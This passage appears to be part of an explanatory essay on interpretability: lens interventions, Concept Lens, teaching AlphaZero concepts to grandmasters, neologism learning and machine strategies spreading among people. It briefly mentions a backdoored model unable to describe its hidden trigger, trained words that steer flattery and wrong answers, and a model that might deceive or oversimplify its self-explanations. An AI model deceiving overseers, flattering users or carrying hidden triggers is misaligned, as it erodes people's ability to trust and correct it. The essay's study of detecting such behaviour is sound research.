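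Other behaviour hardly depended on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal state that the lens labels "Spanish" with the one it labels "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" state controls what the model reports about the language, but not which language it writes in. Someone who relied on the label alone would have expected it to control both.

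In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally.

### Concepts longer than one token

The basic lens can name only single tokens, so an activation that represents a black hole may appear as "black". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the lens to whole phrases with a method called Concept Lens. The method treats high-scoring tokens as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the phrase and continues with an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. The researchers record the activations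 during that sentence and subtract what is common to all phrases. They use the remainder as a direction for the phrase and compare it with the activation they want to read.

In tests on five open models, using 2,400 prompts that hinted at a phrase without stating it, the method ranked the right phrase among its ten highest-scoring entries for 36.6 per cent of prompts on average, or 54.5 per cent when it started from a related tool called R-lens. An earlier method that uses a fixed list of phrases did so for 21.7 per cent.

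Most failures happened because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it themselves, it reached the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model and the lens. An alien concept would fail at the same stage, because nobody has a phrase for it.

In one example, a model received two similar puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory, and answered both with "Noor is the youngest". The method produced the phrase "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory puzzle.

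### Unsaid and unsayable

The model's answer to that puzzle left out the contradiction, but anyone can put it into words. A state that a model doesn't verbalise may still be easy to verbalise. Gurnee and colleagues show this with a model that had to break lines of text at a regular width. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, even though it must have been tracking the length. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer to "65", but a similar swap had no effect on where it broke the lines. The same information can thus be outside the J-space in one task and inside it in another. The 90 per cent or more of variance outside the J-space therefore doesn't measure how much is inexpressible, and some of it probably concerns familiar things such as parts of speech.

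A model may also be unable to report a state that researchers can describe. Qwen's difficulty with the native languages of essay writers is one case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention another, a model that can't describe its hidden trigger although other methods can detect it. The trigger might still be an ordinary word or date.

Showing that nobody could put a state into words would take the same evidence as showing that a concept is alien. None of these studies looked for that evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some information may be impossible to put into words, and say it is unclear how much this limits their method.

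Supporters of the shared-understanding account can still claim that ordinary words name many of the steps in a model's unspoken reasoning, and that replacing one with another often has the effect expected from their usual meanings. But they can't claim that such words cover everything the model uses, because the lens can only score tokens and the verbalizer can only write English.

Supporters of the relational account can point out that the lens defines a state by its effects on what comes later, which is a relation. Researchers could also tell what "spider" and "Spanish" stood for by seeing which answers changed after the swaps and which didn't. The relational approach may be most useful where the names worked worst, as with number words, whose swaps were the least reliable of the four categories. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation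 of them may not match the words for numbers. To find out, researchers would have to trace what those states do without assuming that "three" or "seven" is the right name for them.

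## Teaching people concepts taken from a model

A beginner at chess has no concept of a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, but she can learn it from a few examples and then spot forks in new positions. If people can learn one of a model's concepts in the same way, they were always capable of understanding it, even if nobody had a word for it. Testing learners on new cases also measures human understanding directly, whereas another language model usually scores feature labels.

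In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed calling machine learning "ultra-strong" if a system could communicate what it had learned in a form that improved people's performance. On the usual reading, those people must do better than others who study only the data. The comparison matters because people learn something from examples even when nobody explains them.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

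AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of its concepts to four of the world's best players. (Schut and colleagues had released a preprint of the study in 2023.)

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that there is often a concept behind the preference, and that it is more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ its activation after $t$ moves of a rejected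 line. They looked for the direction $v$ that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, so the method favours directions that involve only a few units. As written, the formula has a useless solution in which every number in $v$ is zero, so a working version must also require a minimum difference between the two sides.

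Suppose a layer had only two units and the required difference was 1. The preferred line produces the activations (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and the rejected line produces (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) meets the requirement at both steps, because the first unit's activation is higher on the preferred line by 1 at the first step and by 2 at the second. No direction with a smaller total meets it. The concept would be whatever the first unit tracks.

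To make accidental solutions less likely, the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

The researchers also wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they chose positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With a gap of that size, the stronger version should score about 61 per cent of the points against the weaker one.

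### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the directions were no use for teaching, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers collected positions where each direction's inequalities hold, called "prototypes". They then tried to teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the test positions. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

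This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. Some were removed because the student already knew the concept, so the figure doesn't measure how many concepts are unteachable. For the remaining directions, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

Students trained on prototypes learned more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they also improved more on the random positions. They may therefore have learned more about chess in general from the prototypes, as well as a particular concept.

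The researchers measured novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. Call these $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. The novelty of a concept direction $v$ is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2,$$

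which is positive if $k$ directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild $v$ more accurately than $k$ directions from human games. They kept a concept only if the result was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original directions.

A positive score shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. It doesn't show that people lack the concept, since a grandmaster might know an idea and consider it too risky to play. But the method starts from the program's own preferences, so it can find directions that Lomasov and colleagues could not have found by searching another chess network for six human themes.

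### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions, some of them in blitz or women's chess. The test had three phases:

1. **Before.** Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. **Learning.** The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. **After.** The player tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

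An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player worked on different concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
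| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but this error is hard to reconcile with their breakdown. If eight concepts gained at least one puzzle each, two lost at least one and the total gain was 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the reported standard error would make it. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept that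 needs repeating on a larger scale.

A bigger problem is that the main article describes no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. But the student networks that trained on prototypes also got better at unrelated positions, and the same could have happened to people. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles unrelated to the concepts in the final test. If that group had improved just as much, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style and not about any particular concept. Without this comparison, the study doesn't meet Michie's standard.

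### The concept or a useful neighbour

Two puzzles from one concept show what the players had to learn. In the first, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight and provoked Black into advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice close to White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson, but two of the four afterwards.

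Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages. They warn that this description may be incomplete, and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also fitted a graph connecting the new direction to known chess concepts, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. These links narrow down what the direction might represent, but many ordinary chess plans involve both.

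The grandmaster may have learned something simpler, such as "look for a quiet preparatory move before the obvious one". A player using that rule would solve some of the new puzzles without having learned AlphaZero's concept. Several rules fit any small set of examples, which is the same difficulty Quine's linguist has with "gavagai". Researchers could test which rule a player learned by using positions where the simpler rule and AlphaZero's concept recommend different moves. They could also include positions where the concept doesn't apply, to see whether players use it anyway.

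It is also unclear how alien the concept was. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the grandmasters were surprised by where and how AlphaZero combined them. One grandmaster called a plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on keeping valuable pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. On this reading, the players already knew most of the ideas involved and had to learn new connections between them. A relational theorist could count that as a new concept, while a supporter of the shared-understanding account could call it a new use of old ones.

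### The case for new words

The players learned the concepts without having names for them. Hewitt and colleagues think people will need names to go further, because they can't easily discuss an idea they have to describe from scratch every time. Grandmasters talk about each other's games using words such as "fork" and "pin", which players developed together over many games. A good word is precise enough to be informative but general enough to use often. It also combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

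One objection to creating new words is that a long description in existing words can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true for any concept, but reply that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. This concedes a lot to the shared-understanding account, because if ordinary language can describe every machine concept, people could in principle manage without new words, even though the words would be a great convenience. They also accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They expect new words to work best for concepts just beyond what people already grasp, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with guidance but not alone.

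Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen, because a system that outperforms people must be able to do things people don't know how to do. But better performance doesn't always come from different concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone without a different concept of multiplication. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one possible source of superhuman play.

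### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt and colleagues also proposed a way to make such words. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it can read. Researchers add an invented word with an embedding of its own and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They then collect answers that share some property and pair each with a request for an answer of the invented kind. In the simplest version, training looks for the embedding $e$ that makes these answers most probable:

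$$\min_e\; -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log P(y \mid x, e),$$

where $x$ is a request containing the new word and $y$ is an example answer. Since only $e$ can change, whatever the model learns about the property has to fit into the meaning of one word.

In their first experiments, Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words on preferences between answers. Two stood for human concepts, the length of an answer and the diversity of a set of answers. The third, good$_M$, stood for a machine concept, the model's own standard of a good answer, and they used it to study what kinds of answer the model rates highly.

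Researchers can also use the new word to ask the model what it has learned. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked for synonyms or a definition and called the reply a self-verbalization. The model could make up its reply, so they tested the reply by putting it into the request in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The reply passes if it changes the model's answers in the same way the new word did.

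In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, new words controlled flattery, incorrect answers, text length and more complex concepts from a standard benchmark. The researchers could also train words for several concepts together. The model described the word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

That definition would mislead a person, because an incorrect answer can be complete, coherent and meaningful. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, describes a stranger case. The researchers trained a word on terse, single-sentence answers and asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which they took for a failure. Then they asked the model for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe. After a short introduction, the entire recipe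 was "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone, so for this model "lack" was a better description than the researchers' own. The word "lack" also made Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, answer more briefly than usual.

The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" is direct evidence for one claim of the relational account, because the word affects the model differently from how its ordinary meaning would lead a person to expect. But the concept behind it is familiar. Anyone can recognise a terse answer, and the researchers chose the training examples for their terseness.

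Plug-in evaluation tests whether a definition works on the model, and a definition can pass while teaching people nothing. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness, because they can identify an activation without explaining it. Researchers would have to give a definition to people to find out whether it teaches them anything. They could take the invented direction that fires on lies and deceptive cadences, train a new word on passages where it fires, and ask the model to define the word. One group of people would read the definition and some of the passages, and another would read only those passages. If the first group was better at predicting where the direction fires in new texts, the definition would meet Michie's standard.

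The researchers don't yet know when models can define their new words. The blog post suggests that defining a word may be harder when no particular words in the examples reveal the concept. Those are probably the cases where people would most need a definition.

### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

A concept that only four grandmasters can use hasn't become part of chess. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied whether people pass on a strategy that a machine discovered. Their 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network whose links were each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early on, because only those links led to the ones worth 400. People tend to avoid early losses, so the researchers expected few participants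 to find this strategy.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were machines. The machines practised on 1,000 networks, while the people practised on about six. Everyone in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and then solved new networks themselves.

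In the 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, people learned it in the next generation. In nine of these, at least one person used it in every later generation, after the machines were gone, while the other six lost it. The populations that began with machines led by about 405 points on average in the first generation to learn from the machines, and by about 230 in the last generation.

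Unlike the AlphaZero study, this experiment had a control group, and it shows that people can learn a machine's strategy from demonstrations alone and teach it to others. The strategy was not alien, though, and was easy to put into words. In each later generation, about 30 to 50 per cent of people mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so the strategy spread by example.

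The strategy also spread because learners could see who had the highest scores. In the generation after the machines, 90 per cent of learners chose to learn from a machine. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations whose members copied someone at random, adding machines no longer helped. A concept for monitoring a model's deception might be harder to pass on than a winning strategy, because its users may seldom find out whether they applied it correctly.

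### Models as teachers

Unlike a fixed set of puzzles, a language model can respond to a player's misunderstandings. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose having models teach people about themselves through conversation. The model would track what a user knows and finds confusing, and adapt its explanations. In their hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play. It introduces a new word for one of its own concepts and designs puzzles around it, and the player can ask why a different move wouldn't work.

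Such a teacher could fix the main weakness of learning from examples. If a player seems to be following the simpler rule about quiet moves, the model could show them a position where that rule fails. This would give learners the neighbouring contrasts they need, according to the relational account.

The method depends on the model cooperating and describing itself accurately. When deception is a serious possibility, Kim and colleagues recommend examining the model's internals instead, or combining the two approaches by questioning the model while changing its internal states and checking whether its explanations match the effects. Even an honest model might give a simplified concept because that satisfies the user.

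The results would also be hard to evaluate. Each lesson depends on the learner's replies, so researchers can't easily repeat one or isolate what made it work. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners for some tests. That would be cheaper, but the example of "lack" shows that a word may mean a great deal to a model without being useful to a person, so these tests can't replace testing people.

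### When teaching fails

A failed lesson is hard to interpret, partly because small tests often miss real learning. Suppose every AlphaZero concept was equally learnable, and each lesson raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25 to 50 per cent, close to the actual averages. With four puzzles before and four after, about a third of the concepts, or four or five of the 13, would still show no gain by chance. In the study, five showed no gain, so the result gives no reason to think those concepts were harder to learn than the others.

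Even a clear failure to learn could have causes other than an alien concept. The direction might have been noise, the examples might have left out contrasts that learners needed, or the learners might have needed more time or background knowledge. Schut and colleagues chose champions for their background knowledge, and suspect that other players would need different teaching methods.

The student network helps to rule out some of these explanations. If another network learns from a set of examples and applies the lesson to new ones, the examples contain something learnable. If expert players then fail to learn from the same examples, despite plenty of time and several teaching methods, the cause is probably a difference between people and networks. Researchers would also have to intervene on the model to show that it uses the distinction. Together these results would be good evidence that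 the concept is alien to people now. They could not show that it will always be alien, because a better teacher or better examples might still succeed.

The AlphaZero study can't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers discarded any direction a student network couldn't learn quickly. To estimate that, they would have to try to teach a random sample of the distinctions AlphaZero uses, including the ones that are hard to teach.
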